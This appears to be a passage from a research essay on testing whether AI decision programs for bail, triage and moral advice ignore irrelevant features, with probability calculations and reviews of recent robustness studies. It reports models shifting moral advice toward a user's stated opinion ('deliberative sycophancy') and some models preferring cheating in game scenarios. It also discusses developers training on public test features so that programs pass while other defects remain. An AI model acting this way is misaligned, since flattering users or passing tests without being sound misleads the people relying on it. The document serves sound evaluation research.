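In an exploratory audit, a researcher tries many perturbations to find where a bail program might be going wrong, then reads the cases in which its recommendation changed. Wrongly labeling a feature irrelevant mostly wastes the researcher's time here, and a researcher reading two files that differ only in the defendant's employment may notice that employment could matter after all. But leaving out a valid label could mean that nobody ever looks for a real defect. Agreement between two of the four sources, or even one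 source alone, may therefore be enough for this purpose.

False labels do more harm when a court uses the results to decide whether to adopt the program. A false label can keep a sound program out of use and damage its developer, and defendants suffer too if the court falls back on a worse program. But the developer can dispute the label, and the court can reverse its decision. Missing a defect also harms people, because a faulty program goes into service. If a false label is as bad as losing ten or twenty valid ones, requiring only three of four sources to agree is the better rule for accuracy. A tester may still want unanimity because it makes the accusation easier to justify.

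The danger is greatest when a developer uses the labels to train the system. Training then penalises the system whenever its answer changes with the feature, so it learns to ignore the feature. For instance, hardly anybody mentioned pregnancy in the open British survey, but most people who were asked about it directly wanted it to count in a patient's favour. A developer who relied on the open survey might train a triage program to ignore pregnancy. The program would then misjudge pregnant patients wherever hospitals used it, and it would still pass every invariance test for pregnancy that used the same false label.

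Suppose that in training a false label does as much harm as 200 missing valid ones. Moving from three votes to four then reduces the total harm by about 68% without blind spots, but by only 13% with the 5% blind spot, because most of the remaining harm comes from mistakes that all four sources share. Unanimity is still the better rule, but the developer would do more good by looking for evidence that the feature matters. The developer can also train and test on cases in which the answer should change, like the second set that Chen and colleagues added for legal AI, because a program that has learned to ignore too much will fail some of them.

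### The chance of missing every defect

Missing labels matter because each one is a place where a defect can go unnoticed. Suppose a program has d defects, each of which makes it react to one truly irrelevant feature. The tests cover a share c of those features and always find a defect in a feature that they cover. If the defects are scattered at random, each one escapes with probability 1 − c, and the chance of missing all of them is

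(1 − c)ᵈ.

Under the unanimity rule in the example, c is 0.52, so a single defect goes undetected 48% of the time. Three defects all go undetected 11% of the time, and five all go undetected 2.5% of the time. Under the threshold rule, a single defect goes undetected 11% of the time, and three almost never all do. So even a test with modest coverage can show that a program with many scattered defects has something wrong with it. It is much less useful for finding every defect, since it misses about half of them on average.

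Defects are probably not scattered at random. A program that learns from past decisions will pick up whatever influenced those decisions, and judges and doctors have had more reason to consider employment or disability than the order of two arguments. Developers have also had years of warnings about race. Suppose a defect is k times as likely to affect any given untested feature as any given tested one. The chance that a particular defect lies within the tests is then

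c / (c + k(1 − c)).

With k = 3 this falls from 52% to 27%, and the chance of missing three defects rises from 11% to 39%.

Several defects may also have one cause. For instance, a bail program trained on a harsh court's decisions might penalise defendants for being unemployed, badly educated and homeless, all of which are contested features. If a program's defects are always either all in tested features or all in untested ones, the chance of missing every defect stays at 48% however many there are.

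Training on the agreed features has a similar effect. Suppose a developer removes 90% of the defects in those features and leaves the rest alone. An untested feature is now ten times as likely to be affected by a remaining defect as a tested one, so k = 10. The tests cover only about one in ten of the remaining defects, and the chance of missing three is 73%. The program has fewer defects than before, but a pass is much weaker evidence that the untested features are safe.

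Training a program to ignore surnames might also teach it to ignore other irrelevant details, but testers can't assume this. To check this, they would have to test features that the developer did not train on, and a public list of agreed features contains none. Testers can publish the list but keep the test cases secret, which at least prevents the developer from training on those exact cases.

### More test pairs do not increase coverage

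This section has so far assumed that tests detect every defect in the features they cover, but real tests can miss some. A test's power is the probability that it detects a defect of a given size when the defect exists. Suppose swapping the surname changes 2% of a program's recommendations, and the program always gives the same answer to the same case. Testing 50 pairs of cases then has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of revealing at least one change, and testing 150 pairs has a 95% chance.

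A tester can increase power by testing more pairs, but more surname swaps will not reveal how a program treats disabled people. If coverage is c and power is w for every tested feature, the chance of missing all d scattered defects is (1 − cw)ᵈ. With c = 0.52 and w = 0.8, the tests miss all three of three defects about 20% of the time, compared with 11% at perfect power (w = 1).

Suppose the program passes every test. If it fails on a share p of all such pairs, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent pairs is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. For 300 pairs the limit is about 1%, the same as for the reader who looked for exceptions to a label.

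This result applies only to the kind of pairs the tester drew. Suppose the 300 pairs cover 30 features, with ten pairs each. The average failure rate across these features is below about 1%, but the upper limit for any single feature is 26%, because the tester has only ten pairs for it. The limit is weaker still if the tester made all the pairs from a handful of case files, because the pairs are then not independent.

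For untested features, the upper limit on the failure rate is 100%. If the tests cover 52% of the irrelevant features and every feature has equal weight, the only guaranteed limit on the overall failure rate is 0.52 × 1% + 0.48 × 100%, or about 48.5%. A program is unlikely to fail on every untested feature, but the 300 successes can't rule it out. Any lower estimate depends on an assumption about how similar the tested and untested features are.

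The 3/n rule also assumes that a sound program never changes its answer. If the noise floor is 3%, a tester should expect about nine changes in 300 pairs even from a program that ignores surnames. The tester then has to estimate the excess over the noise, which takes many more pairs. In the earlier example of a three-point excess (12% against 9%), 300 pairs for each comparison give a margin of error of about five percentage points, too wide to tell the excess from zero. Narrowing the margin to one point would take about 7,200 pairs for each comparison.

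### Benchmarks that keep only agreed cases

Makers of moral benchmarks already discard cases on which people disagree. Their filter applies to whole cases rather than to individual features, as the unanimity rule does, but their experience still shows how much requiring agreement can remove and whether the cases that remain are too easy.

*Aligning AI With Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a collection of more than 130,000 short scenarios about justice, duties, virtues, well-being and everyday morality. One part comes close to asking people to label which features are irrelevant. Crowd workers described how someone usually treats another person and wrote reasonable and unreasonable explanations for treating that person differently, and the AI system had to tell the reasonable explanations from the unreasonable ones.

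Hendrycks and colleagues told writers to avoid divisive subjects such as mercy killing, then had other workers label the scenarios again. In three of the five areas, they kept a scenario if at least four of five workers agreed. For virtues, all three workers had to agree on whether a character trait fitted. Longer stories came from a Reddit forum where users vote on whether the person posting behaved badly, and these needed at least 100 votes with 95% on one side. The paper gives the number of scenarios that remained in each area but not the number dropped, so nobody can calculate from it what share the agreement rules removed.

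Requiring four out of five workers to agree is a fairly weak test. A scenario that divides the public evenly would pass 38% of the time if the workers only had to agree with one another, and 19% of the time if they had to agree with the writer. The Reddit requirement is far stricter, although the people who vote there are not a representative sample.

The workers who wrote and labeled the scenarios were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Britain, so they could share blind spots that agreement among them would not reveal. As a check, the researchers asked workers in India to label the short scenarios about everyday morality. The Indian workers' majority verdicts matched the original labels 93.9% of the time. The researchers suspect that many of the mismatches came from unfamiliar idioms and other misunderstandings, so the mismatch rate is not a measure of moral disagreement.

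Scenarios that were clear to people were hard for the AI systems of 2020. The best one averaged 71.0% on the ordinary test and 47.9% on a harder version, made from scenarios that were difficult for two small models. Scoring was strict for justice, duties and virtues, where a system got credit only if it classified a whole group of related examples correctly. These scores are too old to show whether current systems score as high as the test allows. Researchers still use the collection, for example in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (2026), but that doesn't prove that it still separates good systems from bad ones.

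*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) gives better figures on discarded cases for MoralChoice, its survey of language models. For the survey's low-ambiguity half, GPT-4 wrote 1,142 scenarios, each meant to have one clearly better action. The researchers removed duplicates and incoherent scenarios, then those that a majority of three human annotators considered ambiguous, which left 687. They do not report how many they removed for each reason, so the agreement requirement removed at most about 40% of the scenarios.

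Some of the scenarios that survived are very easy. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), which uses MoralChoice to measure how similarly two AI systems choose, gives the example of a surgeon who can follow procedures to save the patient or make a critical mistake. In another, a lifeguard must decide whether to help a struggling swimmer. Most of the 28 models that Scherrer and colleagues tested in 2023 strongly favoured the better action in such scenarios. The clearest exceptions were the smallest models, some of which changed their answers with the order of the options or the form of the question. In a few scenarios about sport and games, at least seven models strongly preferred cheating, such as faking a foul in basketball.

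Most models thus already scored near the maximum, and a test on which nearly every system does well is of little use for identifying the best one. But a model that usually picks the right action can still fail an invariance test. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put unrelated stories before the same low-ambiguity scenarios. In one small model, unpleasant stories lowered the average probability of the right action by more than 30 percentage points.

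A tester who uses only agreed features can still use hard cases. Lawyers who disagree about whether Mr Baker should go free may still agree that his surname is irrelevant. Hard cases may even make the test better at detecting reliance on irrelevant features. Random rewording changed the human rights classifier's output only when it was close to its decision threshold, and a program is more likely to be close to its threshold on a difficult bail application than on an easy case such as a drowning swimmer.

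## Do current AI models still fail tests on uncontroversial features?

Tests confined to agreed features are worth running only if some AI systems fail them. The leading models of early 2026 mostly ignore small talk and stray details, but they still change some of their moral advice when a user reorders the same arguments or spreads them over several messages. In most of the experiments, the researchers themselves decided which features were irrelevant, so a tester who follows the unanimity rule can use only part of this evidence.

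### Unpleasant stories before a moral question

Psychologists have reported that people are more helpful near the smell of cinnamon rolls and less helpful near a noisy lawnmower. Shaw and colleagues tested language models for similar effects. They took 30 short narratives and 30 photographs from collections made for research on emotion, and sorted each set into ten pleasant, ten neutral and ten unpleasant items. The pleasant stories include one where you read the newspaper over breakfast, the neutral ones include one where you untangle your hair after a party, and the unpleasant ones include one where a foul-smelling drunk grabs your sleeve outside a railway station. The written version of the test put a story before each moral question and joined the two with the word "Later".

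They tested GPT-4.1 and three small open models with three or four billion parameters (the numbers set during training). The table shows the results for the easy scenarios from MoralChoice, in which one action follows a moral rule and the other breaks it. A model's score is the average of p₁/(p₁ + p₂) over the scenarios, where p₁ is the probability it gives to the action that follows the rule and p₂ is the probability it gives to the action that breaks it.

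| Model | No story | Pleasant story | Neutral story | Unpleasant story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |
| Qwen3 4B | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |

Llama's score fell by about 30 percentage points after an unpleasant story, but it also fell by about 20 after a neutral one, so most of the drop seems to come from having any long passage before the question. Qwen reacted more clearly to unpleasantness, since only the unpleasant stories lowered its score.

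GPT-4.1 lost only one percentage point, but the change was statistically significant and made the wrong action about seven times as likely (1.25% against 0.18%). Its choices in hard dilemmas did not change significantly. When it was asked whether everyday actions were wrong, its average probability of answering "wrong" rose from 29% to between 32% and 35% after any story, with the largest rise after a neutral one. Qwen's rose from 12% to 33% after an unpleasant story. Shaw and colleagues also tested two small models with photographs, which had much weaker effects than stories.

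Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context made two of them more sensitive to the stories. Larger models were not consistently less sensitive than smaller ones from the same family. Letting Qwen reason before answering reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

Nobody outside the research team checked that the stories were irrelevant. Shaw and colleagues removed extreme events such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from ordinary duties, but they concede that they cannot guarantee irrelevance for every purpose. Whether all four sources would agree that the stories are irrelevant depends partly on the question. The MoralChoice question was "Which of the following would you do?", and the story had just happened to the same "you". Someone who has just been harassed by a drunk may be less likely to help a stranger, so the story is relevant to predicting what the person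 would do and irrelevant only to what they should do. Qwen's written reasoning suggests that it treated the question as a prediction, because it considered how a bad mood might influence the user's decision.

The label is safer when the model judges other people's actions, because the unpleasant experience then happened to the judge. No appeal court would uphold a longer sentence because the judge had met a drunk on the way to work, and no moral theory makes a theft worse for that reason. The crowd and the experts would presumably agree that the experience is irrelevant. However, this version of the experiment put the story in the system prompt, the background instructions in which developers often tell a model what role to play, so a model may have taken the story as a request to answer in character.

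### The same stories with newer models

Kilov and colleagues reused the 30 written stories and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They tested eight models from February to April 2026, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, on 1,000 short cases that GPT-5.4 had written. In one case, the Patel family gathers every New Year to divide the care of its ageing relatives, but Anika wants to hire an agency instead. The researchers put a story before each case, inserted an unrelated chat, or had GPT-5.4 add irrelevant details to the case.

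The models did not have to decide what Anika should do. They had to list every morally relevant feature, three times for each version, and the researchers merged the three lists. A separate program then turned the features into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. If A is the list for the altered case and B the list for the original, the score is

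S(A, B) = (1/|A|) Σ max cos(a, b),

where |A| is the number of features in A, the sum runs over every feature a in A, and the maximum picks the most similar feature b in B. The researchers also computed the score from B to A.

Each model's average was between 0.80 and 0.86. Lists for unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69, depending on the model, so the lists for altered cases were about the same subject as those for the originals. As a check, Kilov and colleagues ran an older model with only half a billion parameters. Several of its scores were close to or below the average for unrelated cases, which shows that the measure can detect a severe failure.

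The test may miss a mild effect of the perturbations, because the researchers did not report how similar two lists for the same unaltered case would be. Claude Opus 4.6's lists for the original and perturbed cases had an average similarity of 0.855, compared with 0.60 for unrelated cases. If repeating the original case would have scored 0.87, the perturbations lowered similarity by about 6% of the gap between a repeat and an unrelated case, but if a repeat would have scored 0.95, they lowered it by 27%. The repeat score could be roughly estimated from the three answers collected for each case.

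Averaging can also hide a single important change. Suppose a model lists ten features, and nine of them have counterparts that score 0.87. The tenth is the drunk man's smell, which has no real counterpart and scores 0.60. The average is 0.843, only 0.027 lower than if all ten had scored 0.87. Embeddings can also place opposite claims close together, such as "she has a duty to stay" and "she has no duty to stay", because they share most of their words.

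The number of features listed changed significantly in 34 of the 40 combinations of model and perturbation. Kilov and colleagues think the models were splitting the same content into more or fewer features, but acknowledge that their measure might be too coarse to detect a real moral shift.

Kilov and colleagues' results are compatible with those of Shaw and colleagues, because a model can notice the right features and still choose badly. Two judges may both list the victim's injury and the defendant's provocation, yet only one may send the defendant to prison. The experiments also differ in the size and age of the models, and Kilov and colleagues set every model to reason at length before answering. Better models probably explain much of the difference in results, since GPT-4.1 was already fairly steady on the first measure and the tiny model did badly on the second. Testing this would require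 asking the newer models to choose an action after the same stories.

The two experts who checked the added details read only 30 cases. Even if they had found no problems, up to about 10% of the remaining cases could contain one. The Patel case shows how this might happen. In the altered version, a clock ticks, a spoon taps a glass, and Anika works as a nurse. All four sources would probably agree that the clock and the spoon are irrelevant. But the family is arguing about who should look after its old people, and somebody could reasonably think that a nurse has more to offer, or that she already does enough caring at work, so the unanimity rule would exclude her job from the test.

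### Small edits and a misleading noise floor

*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (Van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) directly measured models' verdicts on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who was at fault. The four models tested were GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B. Each could blame the narrator, the other party, both or neither, or ask for more information. For the mildest perturbations, another model deleted one sentence from a post, changed a trivial detail such as the weather, or added an irrelevant sentence.

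These edits changed 7.5% of verdicts. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva concluded that the changes were largely noise, because the models had contradicted themselves on 8.3% of unedited posts, but the two percentages are not comparable. The 8.3% is the share of posts on which three runs did not all agree, whereas each edited post had only one chance to differ from the majority of those runs.

Suppose a model gives its usual verdict on a post 90% of the time and one other verdict the rest of the time. Three runs will disagree 27% of the time, but a fourth run will differ from the majority of the first three only about 12% of the time. The second rate is the right one to compare with the rate for edited posts. With two possible verdicts, it is always between one-third and two-thirds of the first rate, which is the published figure. The noise floor is therefore roughly 3 to 5.5%, below the 7.5% for edited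 posts. For GPT-4.1, the most consistent of the four models, it is about 1 to 3%, against 7.3% for edited posts.

Small edits therefore probably changed some verdicts, perhaps two to five in every hundred beyond chance. The cause could be a defect in the models or in the labels. Two reviewers read 100 altered posts and found the central conflict intact in all of them, but up to about 3% of the full set could still have lost it. All four sources would usually agree that changing the weather is irrelevant, but nobody can agree in advance that deleting a sentence is harmless without knowing what it said.

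### The order and timing of arguments

In *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs*, Tennant, Henke and colleagues (2026) simulated 48,000 conversations to see whether a model's moral advice stays the same when only the presentation changes. The conversations were based on 200 dilemmas, half about everyday life and half about choices an AI system might face. The team tested four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the team works at Google DeepMind, and the two Gemini models are Google's.

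In one dilemma, a user buying supplies for a charity event finds that the affordable goods come from sweatshops. The charity needs the supplies, but buying them supports bad labour practices. The researchers swapped the order of these two arguments and sent them either in one message or in two, with a reply from the model in between. The user's last message always ended with "So what do I do?" Gemini 3.1 Pro rated the final advice from −1 (definitely don't) to 1 (definitely do).

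In some conversations, the user also remarked on the lovely weather before the final question. On average, this didn't change any model's advice, and neither did typing the remark in capital letters. This result partly fills the gap between the two studies of irrelevant stories, because it concerns the verdicts of recent models. But small talk is a much weaker distraction than a drunk grabbing your sleeve, and an average can hide changes in opposite directions.

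In the everyday dilemmas, adding a relevant constraint moved the models' average advice by up to 0.66 points. So the models were not just ignoring everything the user added when their advice stayed steady despite mentions of the weather.

Reversing the order of the two arguments, however, flipped the recommendation for or against the action in 13 to 22% of cases, depending on the model. Splitting the arguments over two messages instead of one flipped it in 10 to 24%. All four models tended to favour the later argument when the two came in separate messages, but order had no significant effect on the average advice when both came in a single message.

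Part of each percentage is noise. The researchers ran the models at temperature zero with a fixed seed, a number that makes random choices repeatable, but they did not measure how often the advice changed when they repeated an identical conversation. The rating program also exactly matched the human ratings only 86% of the time.

However, chance cannot explain the tendency to favour the later argument, because random changes should go towards the earlier argument equally often. For example, if 14% of cases moved towards the later argument and 6% towards the earlier one, order would account for at least eight of the 20 percentage points. A tester without a noise floor should therefore report the difference between the two directions as well as the total.

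Tennant and colleagues themselves judged that order and timing were irrelevant. All four sources would agree when both arguments are in one message, but splitting them across two messages can convey extra information. Someone who brings up the sweatshops after hearing the advice to buy may be most troubled by them. The researchers acknowledge that a user might also raise a point later to persuade the model. Stating that the order is random would solve this problem.

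In court, speaking order can already be labelled irrelevant, because procedure fixes who speaks first and a judge can learn nothing from it. The sources would also agree that a defendant should not get a different sentence because the hearing took two days instead of one. A court program that gave a provisional view after hearing the prosecution but before hearing the defence could therefore fail an invariance test that nobody would dispute.

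### Answer labels, instructions and the narrator's voice

The names of the answer options are perhaps the least controversial feature, since they contain no information about the case. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, re-examined an earlier experiment that asked language models to decide crashes like those in the Moral Machine. The original prompt called the two outcomes "Case 1" and "Case 2". Renaming them "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' decisions, and often reversed them.

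Oh and Demberg also found that the earlier experiment had not spread the characters evenly over the two labels. If "Case 1" saved the young more often than the old, a model that tended to choose the label "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving the young. When they balanced the scenarios, some of the apparent moral preferences disappeared and the choices looked random. The models are now several generations old, but the method is still useful. A tester can use it to check whether a model favours one label before taking up the contested question of whether it favours the young.

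Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that the way instructions were given had a large effect on models' verdicts. Moving the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt changed 22.5% of verdicts on unedited posts, and asking models to explain before giving a verdict changed 22.8%. Moving the instructions changed 39% of GPT-4.1's verdicts but 11% of Claude 3.7's. Four models that reason at length before answering were not much more consistent, changing 19.4% of their verdicts across the same kinds of instructions.

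These rates are higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because the researchers chose equal numbers of posts for each of the four ways of assigning blame. Models normally blame the other party more than half the time, and those verdicts are the most stable. Verdicts that blame nobody are much rarer in practice, and they changed 54% of the time when the researchers altered the posts. The comparison with the 7.5% for small edits is therefore unfair. However, the choice of posts does not explain the large differences between models, because all four judged the same ones.

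The position of the instructions should be irrelevant according to all four sources, because the facts and the question are the same. Asking for the explanation first should also be irrelevant, since it may help a model find the right verdict but doesn't change which verdict is right. A third version removed the instructions, and 55% of verdicts changed. This version didn't test invariance, because a model that receives only a story may reasonably offer advice instead of assigning blame.

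Rewriting the posts from a different point of view changed 24.3% of verdicts, well above any plausible noise floor. One version kept the first person but dropped the forum's vocabulary. The other described "the main person" in the third person, and 27.3% of verdicts changed. The two reviewers judged that the rewriting preserved the conflict, but a lawyer might object that a first-person account is testimony from someone with an interest in the outcome, while a third-person account reads like established fact. Courts treat these differently, so the perturbation fails the unanimity rule unless both versions state that nobody disputes the facts.

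### Is the user's opinion irrelevant?

In another part of their experiment, Tennant and colleagues had the user say "I think I should" or "I think I should not" before the discussion began. The final advice of GPT-5.4 Pro and both Gemini models moved towards the user's view by an average of 0.04 to 0.13 points, or 2 to 6.5% of the scale. In single cases the shift reached 1.5 points. The researchers call this moral deliberative sycophancy, because the models adapted their reasons as well as their conclusions. Claude Opus 4.6 showed no significant effect.

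This is not a clear failure on a feature that all sources agree is irrelevant, because in personal matters, what someone wants is often relevant to what they should do. Doctors consider a patient's wishes, and a utilitarian has to consider how much a person will regret a choice. The user may also know facts that the message leaves out. In this experiment, the model's scripted first reply asked the user, "Well, what do you think you should do?", and it would be strange to ask this and then give the answer no weight.

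The evidence from van Nuenen and Sachdeva is just as hard to interpret. One of their narrators asks whether he was wrong to question his girlfriend's choice of caffeinated tea, which tends to make her anxious. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", three of the four models switched from blaming nobody to blaming him. Across all the posts, such self-justification raised the share of verdicts against the narrator by 1.9 percentage points, and a sentence saying that other people blamed him raised it by 4.3 points. If most of a person's friends think he overreacted, perhaps he did, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva note that this second effect may be a reasonable response to new evidence.

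Sources are more likely to agree that a feature is irrelevant if it is defined for a specific task. Suppose a court clerk asks a program for an independent recommendation on bail and adds, "I think he should be released." The clerk has read only the file the program was given. If he is right more often than not, his opinion is some evidence of the right answer, as in Condorcet's theorem. But the court asked for an independent assessment, which is of little use if the program copies the clerk. A lawyer and a utilitarian could therefore both agree that the program should disregard his opinion. A tester could use the user's opinion in a bail test but leave it out of a test on personal advice.

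### Traits of the defendant and of the procedure

In the largest experiment on legal cases, Hu and colleagues tested 16 models as criminal judges. Their collection of case facts, JudiFair, varies 65 features, from the defendant's personal traits to details of the court's procedure.

Two of the features that produced the most bias were the level of the court and the measures authorities took against the defendant before trial. Neither is a proper reason for a longer sentence, but both can be evidence of how serious the crime was. In China, basic-level courts try most criminal cases, and intermediate courts try those that could lead to life imprisonment or the death penalty. Suspects who are likely to receive ten years or more must normally await trial in custody. A careful reader who learns from a short case summary that an intermediate court tried a robbery may infer that the robbery was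 worse than described.

Legal exclusions like the one for occupation in bribery cases would not remove this problem, because they cover features that the law counts as reasons, not features that merely carry information. Under the unanimity rule, both features stay out of the tests unless the file is complete enough for them to add nothing. To find out what drove the results, a tester could check their direction, since longer sentences from higher courts would fit the innocent explanation and shorter ones would not. The tester could also add a line saying that a higher court heard the case only because of a temporary reorganisation, and see whether the difference disappears.

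Sexual orientation, which the same team included, is a stronger candidate for an agreed feature. The Bangalore Principles list it as an irrelevant ground, and neither a retributivist nor a utilitarian has a reason to consider it in a theft case. A survey would still have to confirm the public's view, and a Chinese lawyer would have to confirm that no court could openly give it as a reason. The overall amount of bias in such a large experiment is therefore a poor guide to how models perform on agreed features, so a tester has to select the features that pass and recalculate the results.

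### Which agreed features still expose defects?

The table shows the results alongside the four sources' likely verdict. Every "yes" is an inference, because none of these researchers consulted all four sources.

| Feature changed | Who judged it irrelevant | Would all four sources agree? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark about the weather | Tennant and colleagues | Yes | No average effect on advice from four leading models |
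| Unrelated story | Shaw and colleagues | Yes, if the question is what someone should do | Large effects in some small models, slight ones in GPT-4.1 |
| Details added to the case | Two experts, on a sample of 30 | Usually | Eight models from 2026 listed similar moral features |
| Order of arguments in one message | Tennant and colleagues | Yes | No significant average effect |
| Order of arguments over two messages | Tennant and colleagues | Yes, if the order is known to be arbitrary | Leading models favoured the later argument |
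| One message or two | Tennant and colleagues | Yes | 10–24% of recommendations reversed |
| Names of the answer options | Oh and Demberg | Yes | Frequent reversals in old models |
| Position of the instructions | Van Nuenen and Sachdeva | Yes | 11–39% of verdicts changed in older models |
| Narrator's point of view | Two reviewers, on a sample of 100 | Only if nobody disputes the facts | 24.3% of verdicts changed in older models |
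| User's opinion | Tennant and colleagues | Not in personal advice | Small shifts in three of four leading models |
| Level of the court | Legal experts | No, unless the file is complete | Among the most biased features |

Almost every leading model now passes when a tester adds a remark about the weather to a dilemma, so this test can't be used to rank those models or to learn much about how they would behave in a courtroom. Of the features that all sources agree are irrelevant, the most useful to test now concern the conversation around the case, such as when each argument arrives and how many messages the case is spread across. A tester who submits each case as a single document will miss failures on these features.

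Simple distractions are still worth testing in small models. A hospital or court may choose a small model because it is cheap, or because it can run on local computers and keep files confidential. Llama 3.2 3B picked the better action 96% of the time without a story, so an ordinary accuracy test on the same easy scenarios would not have revealed the problem that appeared after one. A tester who tried only GPT-4.1 would also have missed it.

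There is least evidence about the personal traits that most people associate with unfair treatment. None of the experiments on 2026 models described here varied a person's race, religion or surname, although there is a good case that these features pass the unanimity rule. If a model ignores a remark about the weather, that is weak evidence that it ignores race, because it could learn from past court decisions to treat defendants differently by race but is unlikely to learn to do so by weather. The newest model in these experiments dates from 7 April 2026, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all announced newer ones. A court considering one of those would have to run the tests again, with its own files and its own way of asking the question.

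## How can contested features be tested without claiming agreement?

A tester can measure how a system reacts to a feature without labeling that feature irrelevant. For example, the tester can replace a steady job with unemployment in 500 bail files and count the recommendations that change. The label is needed only to call those changes a defect. Testers can therefore include contested features if they claim less about the results. They can do this in four ways: sorting the results by how far the sources agree, naming the standard that the system should apply, narrowing the task, and checking that the system uses a feature consistently.

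### Reporting results in tiers

The simplest method is to test every candidate feature and publish the results in three tiers. The agreed tier contains the features that all four sources label irrelevant, and only these receive a pass or fail. The majority tier contains the features that three sources label irrelevant, and the contested tier contains the rest. For each feature in the majority and contested tiers, the tester reports the size and direction of the effect alongside the four sources' labels.

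The triage program that always ranks disabled patients last passes every test in the agreed tier. In the contested tier, the tester would report that adding a disability to a patient's file lowered the patient's rank in, say, 95% of pairs and never raised it. The tester would also report that only one of the four sources, the experts, calls disability irrelevant. Few hospitals would buy the program after reading this, even though the tester hasn't called it defective.

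The majority tier may be nearly empty. None of the features in the triage and sentencing tables would fall into it. Age in unavoidable car crashes might qualify under German law, if a good survey showed that the public also considers it irrelevant.

The main weakness is that readers may ignore the tiers. A newspaper can report the employment figure as a failure, and a developer can advertise only its results for the agreed tier. A longer list of features also produces more false alarms. If a tester checks 60 features that have no effect, using a 5% significance level, about three will appear to have one by chance. The tester should fix the list in advance and retest any surprising result on new files.

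### Naming the standard that the system should apply

In a conditional test, the tester tells the system which statute, guideline or moral theory to follow, and tests only the invariances that this standard implies. If yₛ(x) is the answer that standard s requires in case x, then labeling a change T to the case as irrelevant means only that yₛ(T(x)) = yₛ(x). Someone who thinks s is a bad standard can still accept that label.

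For example, a tester can instruct a triage program to follow the British Medical Association's 2020 guidance, then add to a patient's file a disability that does not change the patient's chance of survival. If the patient's rank falls, the program has misapplied the guidance, and a utilitarian who would have written different guidance can agree that this is an error.

The tester should also check that the instruction has an effect. Adding young children to one patient's description should raise that patient's rank under Australia's rule for choosing between patients who would benefit equally, but change nothing under a rule based only on medical benefit. A program that ignores its instructions will rank the patients the same way under both rules and so fail one of these checks.

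The nearest existing practice is part of *MoReBench* (2025), a benchmark of moral dilemmas that scores a model's reasoning instead of its final answer. Besides 1,000 general dilemmas, it has 150 scenarios, 30 for each of five theories: Kant's ethics of duty, Bentham's utilitarianism, Aristotle's virtue ethics, and the contract theories of T. M. Scanlon and David Gauthier. The model has to reason within the assigned theory. Specialists in moral philosophy wrote each scenario's scoring criteria from within that theory, with weights from −3 for a serious fault to +3 for an essential point. Another language model checks which criteria the reasoning meets.

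These scores measure how well a model covers the considerations that a specialist in the theory expects. They don't measure whether its verdict would stay the same if an irrelevant detail changed, because the benchmark doesn't pair each scenario with an altered version. Tennant and colleagues object that a model can justify one answer convincingly when it would have defended the opposite just as readily. Their own paired conversations use 200 dilemmas from the general part of *MoReBench*, so a tester could combine the two methods by naming a theory and then varying the dilemma.

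The criteria with negative weights come closest to irrelevance labels. A specialist could use one to penalise a supposedly Kantian answer for giving weight to a patient's fame. But only about 9% of the criteria in the general part have negative weights, and these criteria penalise what a model writes, so a model that gave weight to fame without saying so would not be penalised.

A failed conditional test can be hard to interpret. If a model changes its verdict when told to reason like Aristotle, it may be biased, or it may just understand Aristotle poorly. The models in *MoReBench* averaged 65.9% on Kantian scenarios and 64.8% on utilitarian ones, but 58.0% on virtue ethics and 56.7% on Gauthier's theory. Someone also has to decide what the theory implies, and the specialists in *MoReBench* may share blind spots, since 83% came from the United States, Britain or Canada.

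A program that passes may follow the doctors' guidance when a tester names it but use some other rule when nobody does. The tester therefore has to use the same instructions the hospital will use. If those instructions don't name a standard, the conditional test shows only what the program can do when asked to follow one.

### Narrowing the task until the sources agree

Sources that disagree about a whole decision may agree about one step in it. For example, age is contested in sentencing, but all four sources would probably agree that changing the defendant's age from 31 to 47 in an assault case file should not change the verdict if the evidence stays the same. Young men commit more assaults, but no court could openly convict a man for being 31, and a utilitarian has good reason to keep guesses based on age out of verdicts.

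The label has exceptions, so the tester has to keep both ages well above the age of criminal responsibility and drop the pair if a witness described the attacker as "about thirty".

Triage can also be divided into two steps. A program might first estimate each patient's chance of survival from the medical record and then rank the patients. The sources disagree about whether past contributions or a record of violent crime should affect the ranking, but neither should affect the survival estimate if the medical facts are the same. Both features can therefore move into the agreed tier for the first step, but age and disability can't because either may affect survival.

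Testing one step doesn't restrict what happens in the others. Even if the survival estimate never changes with a contested feature such as a criminal record, the final ranking can still use that feature to put every patient with a record last. Many language models also produce a ranking directly, without a separate estimate. Such a model may give fair estimates when asked only for those, and still produce an unfair ranking when asked to rank patients. The tester can ask for both and check whether the ranking follows from the estimates, but explaining any difference raises the contested question again.

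### Counting a feature consistently and admitting it

Another approach lets the system count a contested feature, as long as it counts it in the same direction across similar cases and mentions it when explaining its decision. People who disagree about whether unemployment matters can still agree that it should not help one shoplifter and harm another whose case is otherwise similar.

Suppose a tester replaces a steady job with unemployment in 200 shoplifting files. Let a be the number of recommendations that move towards detention and b the number that move towards release. A simple measure of consistency is

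C = |a − b| / (a + b).

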